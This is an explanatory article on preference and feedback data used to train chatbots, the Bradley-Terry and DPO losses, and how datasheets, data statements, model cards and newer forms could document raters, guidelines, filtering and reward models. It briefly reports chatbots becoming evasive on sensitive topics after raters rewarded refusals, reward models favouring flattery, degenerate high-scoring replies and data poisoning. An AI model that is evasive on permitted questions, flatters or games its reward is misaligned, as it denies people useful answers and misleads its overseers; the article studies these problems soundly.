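# Datasheets, data statements and model cards for preference and feedback data

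## What are feedback data, and what are the three documentation standards?

Feedback data are recorded judgements of a language model's outputs that developers use to train a model further. A judgement may be a choice between two answers, a ranking, a score, an edit or a written critique, and it may come from a person or another model. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude learn much of their manner from such data, including when to refuse and how to handle divisive questions. Datasheets, data statements and model cards are standard forms for describing datasets and models. Researchers proposed all three between March 2018 and January 2019 so that people who had not built a dataset or model could find out what went into it and what uses it suited.

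Developers use feedback data late in training. They first train the model on a vast body of text to predict what comes next (pretraining). A pretrained model continues text but does not reliably answer questions. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) illustrates this with Llama 3.1 405B straight after pretraining. Given the opening "The president of the united states in 2006 was", the model supplied George W. Bush and then moved on to the governor of Florida and plant breeders' rights. Tülu 3 405B, which had further training after pretraining, answered in two sentences and stopped.

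Lambert divides that later training into three kinds. Instruction fine-tuning trains the model to imitate example answers. Preference fine-tuning uses feedback data. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards uses automatic checks, such as whether the answer to a mathematics problem is right, so it doesn't need anyone's opinion.

### One preference pair, from prompt to trained model

In a hypothetical example, a model that has already learned to answer questions writes two responses to the prompt "Should the voting age be lowered to sixteen?" Response A gives the best arguments on each side without drawing a conclusion. Response B gives the same arguments, then concludes that sixteen-year-olds should be allowed to vote. A rater, a person who judges model outputs for training, reads both and picks A. The prompt, the two responses and the rater's choice make up one preference pair.

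This record contains little information. In *Preference Data*, a chapter of the same book, Lambert describes interfaces where raters mark how strongly they prefer one answer on a scale of five or eight steps. Developers have often reduced that rating to a win or loss before training. The winning answer may also be a poor one, since it only has to be better than the answer beside it.

Developers cannot afford a rater for every answer a model tries out during training, so a second model stands in for the raters. This reward model is usually a copy of the first one with an extra layer that puts out a single number, the score. To fit it, developers use the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for turning pairwise contests into a scale. The probability that A beats B is the logistic function of the difference between their scores:

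P(A beats B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Equal scores give a probability of 50%. A lead of one point gives about 73%, and a lead of three points about 95%. During fitting, each pair contributes a loss of −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)), which is small when the chosen answer already scores well above the rejected one and large when the reward model has the order wrong. Fitting makes small adjustments to the scores, pair after pair, to reduce the total loss. The probabilities depend only on the gaps between scores, so adding ten points to every answer changes none of them, and a score of 4 means nothing by itself.

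*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) compared this scale to the Elo ratings of chess players, where the gap between two ratings predicts who will win. The paper scaled the idea up to modern neural networks. Contractors given a sentence or two of instruction watched pairs of one- to two-second clips from Atari games and simulated robots, and said which clip they preferred. About an hour of these comparisons was enough to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip, for which nobody knew how to write a reward by hand.

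The last step trains the chatbot itself. It writes answers, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm shifts the chatbot's probabilities towards answers that score well. The quantity to maximise is

average score − β × (distance from the starting model)

The distance is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how far the new model's probabilities have moved from the old ones, and β sets the size of the penalty for that movement. Without the penalty, the chatbot can start to produce text unlike anything the raters compared, where the reward model's scores are unreliable, or repeat a single high-scoring reply. In the voting-age case, the trained model becomes more likely to set out both sides and stop. It probably does so on other political questions too, since the reward model also scores answers to prompts that no rater saw.

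There is a shortcut. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed that a developer can skip the separate reward model and still solve the same problem. Their argument runs as follows. For any reward function r, the model π that does best on the quantity above has a known form: take the starting model's probability for each answer, multiply it by e^(r/β), and rescale so that the probabilities sum to one. Turning that equation round expresses the reward through the model:

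r(x, y) = β log [π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)] + β log Z(x)

Here x is the prompt, y the answer, π₀ the starting model, and Z(x) the rescaling factor, which is hopelessly expensive to compute. But Z depends on the prompt alone, and the Bradley-Terry formula uses only the difference between two answers to the same prompt, so Z cancels. What remains is a loss that a developer can compute directly from stored preference pairs:

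loss = −log σ( β log [π(chosen) / π₀(chosen)] − β log [π(rejected) / π₀(rejected)] )

Training raises the probability of the chosen answer relative to the rejected one, with the largest adjustments for pairs that the model currently ranks in the wrong order. Rafailov and colleagues tested the method on models of up to 6 billion parameters. According to Lambert, it became popular some months later, with the open models Zephyr-Beta and Tülu 2. Because the method has no separate reward model to describe, documentation depends on the preference pairs. Developers who use it also often reuse public pairs, whose responses may come from a different model than the one being trained.

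### When a model does the judging

In AI feedback, a model rates the responses instead of a person. *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022) introduced the approach at Anthropic, the company behind Claude, to train a chatbot to avoid harm without human labels of harm. The chatbot writes two responses to a prompt. A second model, the feedback model, then receives the conversation, one written principle and the two responses marked (A) and (B), followed by the words "The answer is:". The developers store the probabilities that the feedback model assigns to the two letters as the label. They then train a reward model and use reinforcement learning, as before.

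Bai and colleagues called their set of sixteen principles a constitution. One was to choose the less harmful response, the one "a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person" would say. They describe their choice of principles as ad hoc and made for research purposes. For each comparison, they drew one principle at random. They produced 182,831 comparisons this way and mixed them with 135,296 human comparisons about helpfulness. The reinforcement learning stage then added more than 960,000 model-written prompts, for which only the reward model scored the responses.

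Small technical settings also mattered. When the feedback model reasoned in writing before it answered, its probabilities were close to 0 or 1, and chatbots trained on those labels gave more extreme responses. Restricting every label to the range from 40% to 60% led to better behaviour and changed how the chatbot treated people who asked it something objectionable.

AI feedback has spread in large part because it is cheap. Lambert estimates that one human judgement costs about a dollar or more, sometimes above ten dollars per prompt, while one from a model costs less than a cent. His rule of thumb is that human data are noisy with little bias, while AI feedback has little noise and a lot of bias. He seems right about AI feedback, since a single biased model will repeat its bias across hundreds of thousands of labels. The rule seems to understate the bias in human data, though, because Lambert's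 own chapter on preference data lists flattery, wordiness and formatting habits among the tastes that human judgements can pass on to a model.

### How a value choice gets in and disappears

Reasonable people can disagree about whether response A *should* beat response B, for example because they differ on how frank a chatbot should be on a divisive question. Someone has to decide, and that decision can enter the data in at least three places.

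The obvious one is the rater guidelines, the written instructions on what counts as better. Since early 2024, Anthropic has used reinforcement learning to reward responses that come closer to a set of written traits, some of them about political even-handedness. Before the 2026 US midterm elections, Anthropic described the aim as giving different political viewpoints "equal depth, engagement, and analytical rigor". Response A fits that aim well. CBS News, drawing on a Business Insider investigation, reported that xAI, the maker of the chatbot Grok, told its human "AI tutors" to look for "woke ideology" and "cancel culture". In onboarding documents, the company also told them that Grok should avoid claiming that both sides of a debate have merit when they do not. Response B might well win under that rule if the rater thinks the case against votes at sixteen is weak. A company can defend either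 approach, and it cannot determine which to adopt by having raters work more carefully.

Changing the raters can have the same effect, even if the guidelines stay fixed. If ten raters see the voting-age pair and seven pick A, the score gap that best fits their picks is log(7/3), or about 0.85 in A's favour. If raters from a different population are used and only three in ten pick A, the gap becomes 0.85 in B's favour, and training pushes the chatbot the other way. The fitted gap also doesn't show what kind of disagreement produced it. Seven raters firmly for A and three firmly for B give the same gap as ten raters who would each pick A 70% of the time.

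Filtering is the least visible way that developers' choices shape feedback data. In the Atari and robot experiments, Christiano and colleagues left a pair out of the database whenever the rater called the two clips incomparable. That is sensible for robots, but a developer who applied a similar rule to political questions, and discarded pairs on which raters split, would lose the divisive prompts first. The chatbot's behavior on those prompts would then depend on how the reward model extrapolated from other topics, such as cooking and homework. Lambert describes vendors delivering human preference data in weekly batches, with teams expecting to discard a larger share of the early batches for poor quality, which also requires someone to define poor quality.

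In an earlier project, Anthropic asked raters to choose the more harmless of two responses. Replies like "I can't answer that" are harmless, and the resulting chatbot became evasive on sensitive subjects, which Bai and colleagues traced to raters having rewarded evasion. For their later tests, they told raters to prefer the more thoughtful and open response when two were equally harmless, and the measured gap in harmlessness between their two human-feedback models shrank. The later tests also used workers from a different supplier, and Bai and colleagues say only that the new wording "likely" had this effect. Still, the wording of rater instructions plausibly affected both how a chatbot behaved and how harmless it appeared in testing.

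Someone who talks to the finished chatbot can't see these choices. If it won't give a verdict on the voting age, they can't tell whether the guidelines demanded that, the raters happened to like it, or a filter removed every pair that favoured giving one, because each can produce the same behaviour. Publishing the raw labels would be of limited help. Bai and colleagues argue that nobody can feasibly take in the combined effect of tens of thousands of them. To make the reasons for the behaviour clear, the people who made the choices would have to write them down.

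### Three forms for writing it down

*Datasheets for Datasets* (Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues, 2018) observed that machine learning had no standard way to document a dataset, although a model tends to fail when the data behind it do not match the setting where people use it. It proposed datasheets modelled on those in electronics, where every component comes with a sheet describing its operating characteristics and recommended use. Timnit Gebru and six co-authors, most of them at Microsoft Research, posted a first draft on 23 March 2018 and published the final version in 2021. They had first tested the datasheet questions on two well-known datasets, one of photographs of faces and one of film reviews, and around the time of the draft they gave a revised set to product teams at two large technology companies.

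A datasheet is mainly for people deciding whether to use a dataset and for the dataset's creator. Gebru and colleagues also named policy makers, journalists and the people whose data a dataset contains as possible readers. They wanted the questions to make the creator think, so they did not want anyone to automate the answers. They expected some of the questions to matter less for product teams that build internal datasets for proprietary models, and much feedback data comes from such teams.

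Data statements came from linguistics and design research. In *Data Statements for Natural Language Processing*, Bender and Friedman (2018) worried about language technology built on text from one population and deployed on another. They imagine a US hospital that shares its system for spotting disease outbreaks on Twitter with a hospital in Abuja, Nigeria. The system fails there because one component, trained on edited American and British English, discards most local tweets as not English. Developers, researchers and users can learn from a data statement whose language a dataset contains. With one, staff in Abuja could have anticipated the failure.

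Emily Bender and Batya Friedman also wanted data statements to describe who did the labelling, which makes theirs the most relevant of the three standards to the problem of raters. They wrote a sample statement for a collection of about 19,000 tweets labelled for hate speech. The statement lists two groups of annotators: 1,065 crowdworkers, about whom little more than country of residence was known, and experts recruited for their understanding of intersectional feminism. The researcher who collected the labels wanted to find out whether such knowledge would change them. Someone who saw only the labels would have no reason to ask whether it did.

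Model cards document the trained model rather than the data. Mitchell, Wu and colleagues (2018) proposed them in *Model Cards for Model Reporting* after people discovered serious errors in systems that companies had already put to use. Joy Buolamwini, then a graduate student at MIT, had found that commercial face recognition systems failed to detect her face, and she and other researchers later showed that such systems made far more errors on darker-skinned women. Margaret Mitchell and her eight co-authors, who included Gebru and mostly worked at Google, asked developers to release each model with a one- or two-page record of what it is for and how well it works for different groups of people. They wrote for engineers and organisations choosing a model, for policy makers, and for people affected by the model's decisions, who might use the card to seek redress. They meant the card to accompany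 a datasheet or data statement, which would cover the data in detail.

All three forms predate the general use of feedback data in chatbots. Training on feedback data existed by 2017, for games and robots, but OpenAI's InstructGPT set the standard recipe for language models in 2022, and ChatGPT followed at the end of that year. The three groups developed their forms using photographs, film reviews, tweets, and interviews with staff of the Rwanda tribunal. All of this material came from people, and any labels described the material itself, such as whether a face was smiling or a review was favourable. (Hate speech is a harder case, which is why the annotators' politics mattered.) In a preference pair, a model usually wrote the text, and the label describes how a future model should behave.

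## What would the three standards require of a preference dataset and a reward model?

Suppose a company that makes a chatbot has collected 20,000 preference pairs and trained a reward model on them. Sixty raters judged the pairs, 42 from a vendor in Kenya and 18 from a vendor in the United States. Three models wrote the responses: the chatbot in training, its previous version, and another company's open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download. The prompts include the voting-age question.

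This dataset and all the figures about it below are invented. The table lists the fields of the three standards as given in their original papers, and what each field would cover in this example.

| Form | Field | What it would cover |
|---|---|---|
| Datasheet | Motivation | Why the company wanted the pairs, who collected them, who paid |
| | Composition | Number of pairs, contents of a record, meaning of the label, errors, sensitive content |
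| | Collection process | Sources of prompts and responses, raters and their pay, dates, consent |
| | Preprocessing, cleaning and labelling | Discarded pairs, merged ratings, whether the individual ratings survive |
| | Uses | Models already trained on the pairs, uses to avoid |
| | Distribution | Who can get the pairs, licences, other companies' restrictions |
| | Maintenance | Contact, corrections, new batches, deletion |
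| Data statement | Curation rationale | Why these prompts and these three models |
| | Language variety | Kinds of English in the prompts and responses |
| | Speaker demographics | People who wrote prompts; no obvious entry for the responses |
| | Annotator demographics | Raters, and the people who wrote their guidelines |
| | Speech situation | Time, place and intended audience of the text |
| | Text characteristics | Topics and genres, such as homework, code and politics |
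| | Recording quality | Nothing, for written text |
| | Other | Anything left over, such as who selected the prompts |
| | Provenance appendix | Data statements for any older pairs the company reused |
| Model card (for the reward model) | Model details | Starting model, training method, version, date |
| | Intended use | Whose answers the scores suit, and for what purpose |
| | Factors | Topics, languages, rater groups and response models that may affect accuracy |
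| | Metrics | How often the reward model and a rater agree, with a margin of error |
| | Evaluation data | Pairs kept out of training, public benchmarks |
| | Training data | The other pairs |
| | Quantitative analyses | Accuracy for each factor, and for combinations |
| | Ethical considerations | Whose tastes the scores favour, possible harms |
| | Caveats and recommendations | Raters and topics that the tests missed |

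### Filling in the datasheet

A datasheet has fifty questions across its seven sections, plus room in each section for other comments. The first question is why the creators made the dataset. A good answer might read:

> We collected these pairs between March and May 2026 because the chatbot avoided contested questions. We wanted it to set out the main arguments without taking a side. The policy team chose this aim, and the company paid for the work.

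Before any rater saw the voting-age comparison, a reader of that entry could guess that response A, which gives no verdict, would win. An entry such as "To improve helpfulness" would answer the same question but explain almost nothing.

The composition entry is mostly bookkeeping:

> Each record holds a prompt, two responses, the names of the models that wrote them, a rater number and a choice on a four-step scale. Users wrote 14,000 of the prompts. Staff wrote the other 6,000, all on contested topics. Three raters judged each of 2,000 pairs, and one rater judged each of the rest.

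Gebru and colleagues ask creators to disclose any data that reveal political opinions, religious beliefs or health, among other things. This is harder than it looks because ratings, as well as users' prompts, may reveal such information. A single vote for response B on a political prompt reveals little about the rater, but a rater number links it to the same person's choices on dozens of other political prompts.

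Creators may skip eight questions, including all those on consent, if the dataset does not relate to people. Gebru and colleagues recommend interpreting this broadly, so that any text written by people counts, and the invented company should therefore answer all eight. A developer with model-written prompts and AI feedback could argue for skipping them.

Datasheets cover labelling in the same section as cleaning, as something done to raw data afterwards, which is odd for a preference dataset, where the labels are what the company paid for. The section is still useful because it covers filtering. Say the company started with 23,500 pairs and dropped 3,500: 2,100 that raters called ties, 900 that failed the vendors' checks and 500 that contained personal information. If 1,300 of the ties concerned contested topics, which made up about a third of the collection, the company should disclose that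 too, and give a reason for the filter. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) reports that attempts to filter ratings generally made the reward model less accurate, and that leaving out raters with poor agreement rates didn't help.

The same section has a question on whether the creators saved the raw data, which for the 2,000 pairs with three raters means the individual votes. If the company kept only the majority choice, nobody can later tell a 2–1 split from a unanimous vote.

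The questions about uses, distribution and maintenance need less adaptation. Under uses, the company could warn others not to train a Swahili chatbot on the pairs, since every prompt is in English. Gebru and colleagues want the distribution questions answered even for a dataset that only circulates inside a company, and here the open-weight model's licence may restrict what the company can do with that model's responses. They concede that the form suits constantly changing datasets poorly, and recommend a new datasheet for each version when changes are infrequent. With feedback data, the guidelines can change from one weekly batch to the next, so it would be valuable for the maintenance section to include a line such as "Version 2 of the guidelines took effect on 14 April, after 8,200 pairs".

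None of the fifty questions in "Datasheets for Datasets" is about what the labelling guidelines say. Gebru and colleagues ask creators to reproduce the exact wording of any notice they gave to the people whose data they collected, but not the instructions they gave to labellers. A creator could include the guidelines under the question about collection procedures, but could also answer every question without them.

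Mitchell and colleagues assumed that the datasheet or data statement accompanying a model card would cover annotators' instructions, pay and rates of agreement. Datasheets do cover pay, but neither form originally had a field for instructions or agreement rates. The third version of the data statement, which McMillan-Major and Bender (2024) set out in *A Guide for Creating and Documenting Language Datasets with Data Statements*, adds links to the instructions and agreement rates.

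An agreement rate is hard to interpret without the instructions the annotators were given. For *Multimodal RewardBench* (2025), a test set for reward models that handle images as well as text, three annotators judged whether each answer was correct. The share of unanimous judgements rose from 61% to 75% after the instructions were improved.

### When the speaker is a model

Bender and Friedman define a speaker as the individual who produced a piece of language, in speech or writing. They ask for speakers' age, gender, ethnicity, native language and social class because these affect how people use language. The users and staff who wrote the prompts are speakers. The 40,000 responses were written by a model, so they have either no speaker or several. *Tracing the Data Trail* (2026), a survey of research on where training data come from, leaves open whether the author of model-written text is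 the person who wrote the prompt, the company that built the model, or the mix of people whose writing influenced the text.

McMillan-Major and Bender suggest describing the language users in the model's training data, if that information is available. This follows the logic of the original form, but it seems nearly useless for a large chatbot. An enormous number of people wrote the training text, nobody surveyed them, and earlier rounds of feedback have since changed how the model writes. A reader of the invented data statement would learn more from the name and version of each model, the instructions it received, and how many responses it supplied.

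The speech situation is also unusual. Bender and Friedman note that people talk differently to machines than to other people, so the 14,000 user prompts are probably a poor sample of how those users write elsewhere. The 6,000 staff prompts imitate such messages. The responses are written as if for a user, but in this dataset only a rater read them.

The data statement field that carries over best to preference data is annotator demographics. Bender and Friedman also include the people who developed the annotation guidelines in this field, which matters a great deal for feedback data. If three policy staff in California wrote the rule that favours response A, the data statement should describe them as well as the sixty raters who applied it.

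This field is harder to fill in when the work goes through a vendor. One of Bender and Friedman's own examples uses interviews with staff of the Rwanda tribunal. An outside company made the first transcripts, so they recorded that they had no information about the transcribers. They had much the same gap for the crowdworkers in their hate-speech example, but they could give the ages, genders, ethnicities, native languages and income levels of its sixteen expert annotators.

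Sometimes the annotator is a model as well. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025) mentions two public preference datasets, UltraFeedback and Nectar, whose creators used OpenAI's GPT-4 in place of human raters. For such annotators, McMillan-Major and Bender again suggest giving demographic information about the training data "to the extent possible", but nobody outside OpenAI can do this for GPT-4.

Papers that use a dataset should also carry a short data statement of 60 to 100 words. For the invented pairs, one might read:

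> These 20,000 English preference pairs compare responses from three language models. Users of a commercial chatbot wrote 14,000 of the prompts, and company staff wrote 6,000 on contested topics. The raters were 42 graduates in Nairobi and 18 adults in Ohio, all fluent in English. Three staff in California wrote the raters' guidelines, which favour answers that give both sides of a contested question and no verdict. We have no demographic information about the users.

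The last sentence belongs there because McMillan-Major and Bender ask writers to state what they don't know. They reason that a blank could mean either that nobody collected the information or that somebody withheld it.

### What would count as a wrong label?

Gebru and colleagues ask whether a dataset contains errors and whether anyone verified the data. A second person can check the label "smiling" by looking at the face in the photograph, but can only give another opinion on which response in the voting-age pair is better.

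What counts as a rater's error depends on why the company consults raters. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) distinguishes three reasons. Raters may extend the designers' views to cases the designers have no time to judge, in which case an error is any choice the designers would have made differently. Raters may supply evidence, either of a fact or of what a community thinks. Or they may have authority as a representative sample of the public, in which case their choices bind the designers even when the designers disagree.

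Each reason suggests a different instruction. The company could ask raters which response better fits its policy, which one most people would find fairer, or which one the chatbot ought to give. One rater could honestly answer A to the first two questions and B to the third. Coyne argues that many published instructions leave raters unsure which of these questions they are answering, and that this may partly explain why they often agree so little.

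It also changes what agreement means. Suppose all three raters made the same choice on 65% of the invented dataset's ordinary pairs but only 45% of the contested ones. (Coin flips would give 25%.) If the raters were there to apply company policy, the lower figure points to unclear guidelines or careless work. If they were there to represent a divided public, it may accurately reflect that division, and Coyne thinks developers should not use agreement to measure quality in that case. *Learning to summarize* took the first approach. Its "labeler accuracy" was how often a rater chose the summary the researchers preferred, about 73% on average.

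A datasheet can accommodate either approach if the creators explain which one they took. The table below gives a vague and an informative entry for this field and for two discussed earlier.

| Field | Vague | Informative |
|---|---|---|
| Errors (datasheet) | Quality checks ensured accurate labels. | A label is wrong if it breaks the guidelines, as two policy staff read them. They checked 400 labels and rejected 31. We do not count disagreement between raters as error. |
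| Speakers (data statement) | The responses come from a range of language models. | The chatbot in training wrote 18,000 responses, its previous version 12,000 and the open-weight model 10,000. All three received the same instructions, which we attach. |
| Annotators (data statement) | Vendors recruited raters from diverse backgrounds at competitive rates. | Nairobi: 42 raters, aged 21–39, 25 women and 17 men, $5 an hour. Ohio: 18 raters, aged 24–61, 8 women and 10 men, $19 an hour. We did not ask about politics or religion. |

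The vague entry for annotators resembles real ones. *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (2026), a paper on reward models, includes a note on annotators that promises "competitive, adequate compensation aligned with local labor costs" and an effort to include "diverse backgrounds". The note says that three annotators labelled each item, but it doesn't give their countries, pay rates or total number. The stakes were lower in that case because the data was used only for research and testing.

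### A card for the reward model

Mitchell and colleagues wrote two sample model cards, and the one for a toxicity scorer is a fair guide to what a card for a reward model would contain. The scorer, part of Jigsaw's Perspective API, estimates how likely people are to find an online comment toxic. Like a reward model, it learned from people's judgements and outputs a number. The card gives the definition of toxicity used for the labels ("rude, disrespectful, or unreasonable", and likely to make someone leave a discussion), but it doesn't describe the crowdworkers who did the labelling.

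The method used to test the scorer would transfer well to a reward model. The testers put different identity terms into the same template sentences and found that the first version of the scorer did badly on some of them, especially "lesbian", "gay" and "homosexual". A later version did better. The invented company could test its reward model the same way, for example by swapping one party's name for another's in an otherwise identical answer and comparing the scores.

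The intended-use field needs more care for a reward model than for most models. *RewardBench 2* (2025), a benchmark for reward models, tested whether good scores on it carry over to practice. They did when the reward model was used to pick the best of several finished answers. For reinforcement learning, it also mattered whether the reward model and the chatbot came from the same family of models. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) similarly warns that accuracy on a benchmark may mislead if its prompts and answers differ from those in the training run. So a useful entry would list the chatbots that the company has trained with this reward model and advise other developers to test it again with their own chatbots.

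Readers are most likely to misinterpret the metrics field. *RewardUQ* (2026) counts a reward model as correct on a pair if it gives the preferred response the higher score. Accuracy therefore measures agreement with whoever chose the preferred responses. A reward model trained on the choices of raters who like flattery could reach 90% accuracy by scoring flattering responses higher.

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the InstructGPT paper, describes reward models trained on the choices of four out of five groups of raters and tested on the fifth. The models predicted 72.4% of the choices of raters they had learned from and 69.6% of the choices of raters in the fifth group. Pairs of raters agreed about 73% of the time.

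It's tempting to conclude that 73% is the most a reward model could achieve, but that does not follow. Suppose a share p of raters would pick the more popular response in a pair. Then

chance that two random raters agree = p² + (1 − p)²

best possible accuracy on one random rater = p

If every pair divided raters in the same proportion, 73% agreement would mean that about 84% of raters preferred the same response in each pair, and a perfect reward model would reach 84% accuracy. Raters would also agree 73% of the time if they were unanimous on 46% of pairs and evenly split on the rest, but then no reward model could exceed 73% accuracy. An accuracy of 72% might therefore be close to the maximum or well below it, and distinguishing the two cases requires several ratings of the same pair.

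Mitchell and colleagues also want results for separate groups and for combinations of groups, with margins of error. A bare "71% accuracy" for the invented reward model would be true. This entry is better:

> On 1,000 pairs kept out of training, the reward model agreed with the rater 71% of the time. It agreed with raters in Kenya 74% of the time (700 pairs, ±3 points) and with raters in the United States 64% of the time (300 pairs, ±5 points). On contested topics, it agreed with the US raters on 47 of 90 pairs.

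Forty-seven out of ninety is close to chance, so the reward model has learned very little about what the Ohio raters prefer on divisive questions. A chatbot trained with it will probably not reflect their views on those questions.

Real accuracy figures vary by subject too. In *DualEval* (2026), a proprietary reward model picked the human favourite in 87.5% of mathematics pairs but 73.9% of coding pairs, while a public one did so in 70.8% and 57.3%. *DualEval* left out ties, which probably made the task easier, and its test sets were small, with 120 mathematics pairs and 195 coding pairs.

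It is harder to decide which groups of people to include under factors. *Reward Model Perspectives* (Elle, 2025) used seven open reward models to score the possible answers to 493 US opinion-survey questions, turned the scores into probabilities, and compared these with the answers of sixty demographic groups. The models differed in how closely they matched people overall, but the groups they matched best were mostly the same, especially across income brackets and political parties. The closest match was with people from the American South with less formal education. These results are a reason to test by income and party. They are weaker evidence that the models favor Southern opinions, because bare survey options look little like the chatbot answers the models were trained to score, and a model with nearly flat scores would look closest to whichever group was most divided.

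### The chatbot's own card

The invented company will release the chatbot but not the reward model, so the public will see only the chatbot's card. The prompt on that card most relevant to the reward model is for information about training algorithms, which the company could answer with "reinforcement learning". For training data, Mitchell and colleagues accept basic details if the data are proprietary. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card*, for instance, lists "human-preference data" as one of three kinds of data in its post-training dataset.

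Two sentences on the chatbot's card would be enough to connect it to the people who judged its answers:

> We trained this chatbot with reward model 2.1, which learned from 60 raters' choices between pairs of responses. We have attached the reward model's card, the datasheet for the pairs and the rater guidelines.

The company could complete all nine sections in good faith without writing them.

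## Which further fields do human and AI judgements need?

Since 2022, researchers have proposed further forms and checklists that fit feedback data more closely. Some cover the people who label data, others cover what a system learns from the labels, and the newest cover models that judge other models. None documents a preference pair from the prompt through to the trained chatbot, but together they supply most of the fields that the three older standards lack.

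### Raters and their instructions

*CrowdWorkSheets* (Díaz, Kivlichan and colleagues, 2022) lists 25 questions for anyone who pays crowdworkers to label data. The Google team objected to the habit of treating labellers as interchangeable. They cite a project on signs of violence in Twitter posts by gang-involved young people in Chicago. Graduate students in social work labelled the posts after training for the task, but their labels still differed significantly from those of people with ties to the community.

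One of the 25 questions, which datasheets do not include, is what precise instructions the annotators received. Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues (2025) explain in *AI Alignment at Your Discretion* that without full documentation of the guidelines, it is hard to trace how a particular instruction shaped the labels.

Díaz and colleagues also ask which perspectives the developer wanted to favour or keep out, and how. In their hypothetical example, a team labels 20,000 tweets for toxicity. It recruits people who have experienced online harassment and screens out anyone who fails to mark certain tweets the researchers consider unambiguously toxic. Both decisions affect the labels, and the team has to disclose both. For the invented preference dataset, a comparable entry, more useful than the raters' ages, might be "We rejected applicants who preferred one-sided answers in a trial of 20 political prompts."

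Pay affects the labels too. In a survey that Díaz and colleagues cite, 94% of crowdworkers had done work that was rejected or unpaid. A rater who could lose money over an unusual choice has a reason to guess what the company wants, so the entry on pay should cover rejected work. Hourly rates can also mislead. Díaz and colleagues cite a finding that crowdworkers do 18 minutes of unpaid work, such as searching for tasks, for every paid hour. If that held for the invented company's Nairobi raters, their $5 an hour would be about $3.85.

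*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) shows that a real project can fill in much of this. Its Community Alignment dataset came from 3,603 raters in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India, who earned between $28 and $90 an hour depending on country and education. The paper gives the dates of both rounds of collection, the wording of the instructions and the spread of work across raters. The median rater completed 26 conversations, and the busiest completed 249. None of the older standards has a field for that spread, although in a dataset with sixty raters, five of them could have produced half the labels.

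Pushkarna, Zaldivar and Kjartansson (2022), in *Data Cards*, developed a broader form while working with twelve teams at a large technology company. Its 31 themes include "adjudication policies", meaning labeller instructions and the rules for handling differences between raters. For each theme, they recommend a general question, a more specific one and one about reasons. For ties in the invented dataset, these would ask whether the company behind it dropped any, how many it dropped on each topic, and why. Teams found questions about reasons the hardest because they had to put unwritten knowledge into words. With preference data, the answers to these questions are the most likely to reveal a value choice.

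### What the system learns from the judgements

Even a complete description of the raters would not cover what the company did with their choices. Gilbert, Lambert and colleagues (2022) proposed a document about the objective of a learning system in *Reward Reports for Reinforcement Learning*. *Choices, Risks, and Reward Reports* (2022) presents this document as a third form alongside datasheets and model cards.

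A reward report has six sections: system details, the intent of the optimisation, the system's relations with the institutions around it, implementation, evaluation and maintenance. The developer lists the quantities that count towards the reward separately from those it only monitors. If the invented company monitors how well its reward model predicts the Ohio raters but gives that figure no weight in training, a reader can see that nothing in the objective will correct the poor result on contested topics.

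Gilbert and colleagues also ask whether the developer reweights, filters or discards data, and want a changelog with the reason for every update. Their main example is BlenderBot 3, a chatbot that Meta released in August 2022 and meant to improve with user feedback. A single description written at launch soon goes out of date for a system like that. The form is weaker on the source of the reward, because it has a question on how designers engineered the reward function but no section on raters, whose choices largely determine a chatbot's reward.

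*Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023) lists details that could reveal risks if a company disclosed them, including how it selected and trained raters, how it chose examples, what type of feedback it collected and how it checked quality. For prompts that came from a public application, as 14,000 of the invented prompts did, the list also includes what the company did to prevent data poisoning, in which someone plants examples to corrupt the training.

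The most useful field to add to a reward model's card is its loss function, including how it treats disagreement, for example as noise. A company can collect opinions from a carefully balanced group and then train a reward model on them with a loss function that assumes one underlying preference. Casper and colleagues warn that the reward model may then capture the majority's preferences and suppress a minority's as noise. This could be impossible to tell from even an excellent datasheet for the dataset.

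Lambert, Gilbert and Zick (2023), in *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback*, grouped their questions under model, data and optimisation. Several need research and can't be answered on a form, such as whether professional raters follow their instructions or their own values, and whether hours of repetitive labelling change what they prefer. Others could be fields on a form, such as which language model the developer turned into the reward model, since that language model brings biases of its own, and whether judgements about healthcare count the same as judgements about food. Lambert and colleagues add that a developer may reuse a private reward model to train its next chatbot, which is a good reason to list every model trained with it.

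### When a model takes the rater's place

An AI judge has no wage or home country, so much of what Díaz and colleagues ask does not apply to it. *LLJ Cards* (Chehbouni, Medjdoub and colleagues, 2026) offers the fullest replacement, with 45 questions about language models as judges. The cards are mainly for evaluation, but they also cover judges that supply data or take part in training.

The cards have fields for the judge's model family, version, size, settings and date of access, the parts of its prompt, and how its output becomes a final score. Chehbouni and colleagues also ask whose values the criteria embed, which other prompts and models the developer tried, and whether the developer changed the criteria after seeing how the judge behaved. A developer who tries ten prompts and keeps the one whose verdicts look best has put their own taste into the labels, even if the prompt itself is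 neutral.

*Beyond Preferences* (2026) comes close to a complete record for one small dataset. It identifies the judge as the version of GPT-4.1 mini dated 14 April 2025 and prints the prompt template. One model wrote two responses to each of 4,000 prompts, with different settings for randomness, and the judge compared them under a principle drawn at random from a constitution. Some pairs are missing, and the paper explains that the judge could not decide in 24 cases in one version of the dataset and 26 in the other. However, the stored record, as the paper describes it, holds only the prompt, the two responses and the preferred one. It also needs a column for the principle, because without it a later user cannot tell which standard the preferred response met.

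The judge's prompt serves the same purpose as rater guidelines and can be just as ambiguous. Lambert reproduces a well-known prompt that tells the judge to consider depth and level of detail, but not to let length influence the verdict. Longer answers usually have more depth and detail, so the wording alone does not determine what the judge will reward. In *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026), the judge instead scores each response from 1 to 5 under separate rubrics for instruction following, honesty, truthfulness and helpfulness. To turn such scores into preference pairs, a developer has to decide how to combine the four numbers and how to handle ties, and the form should record those decisions too.

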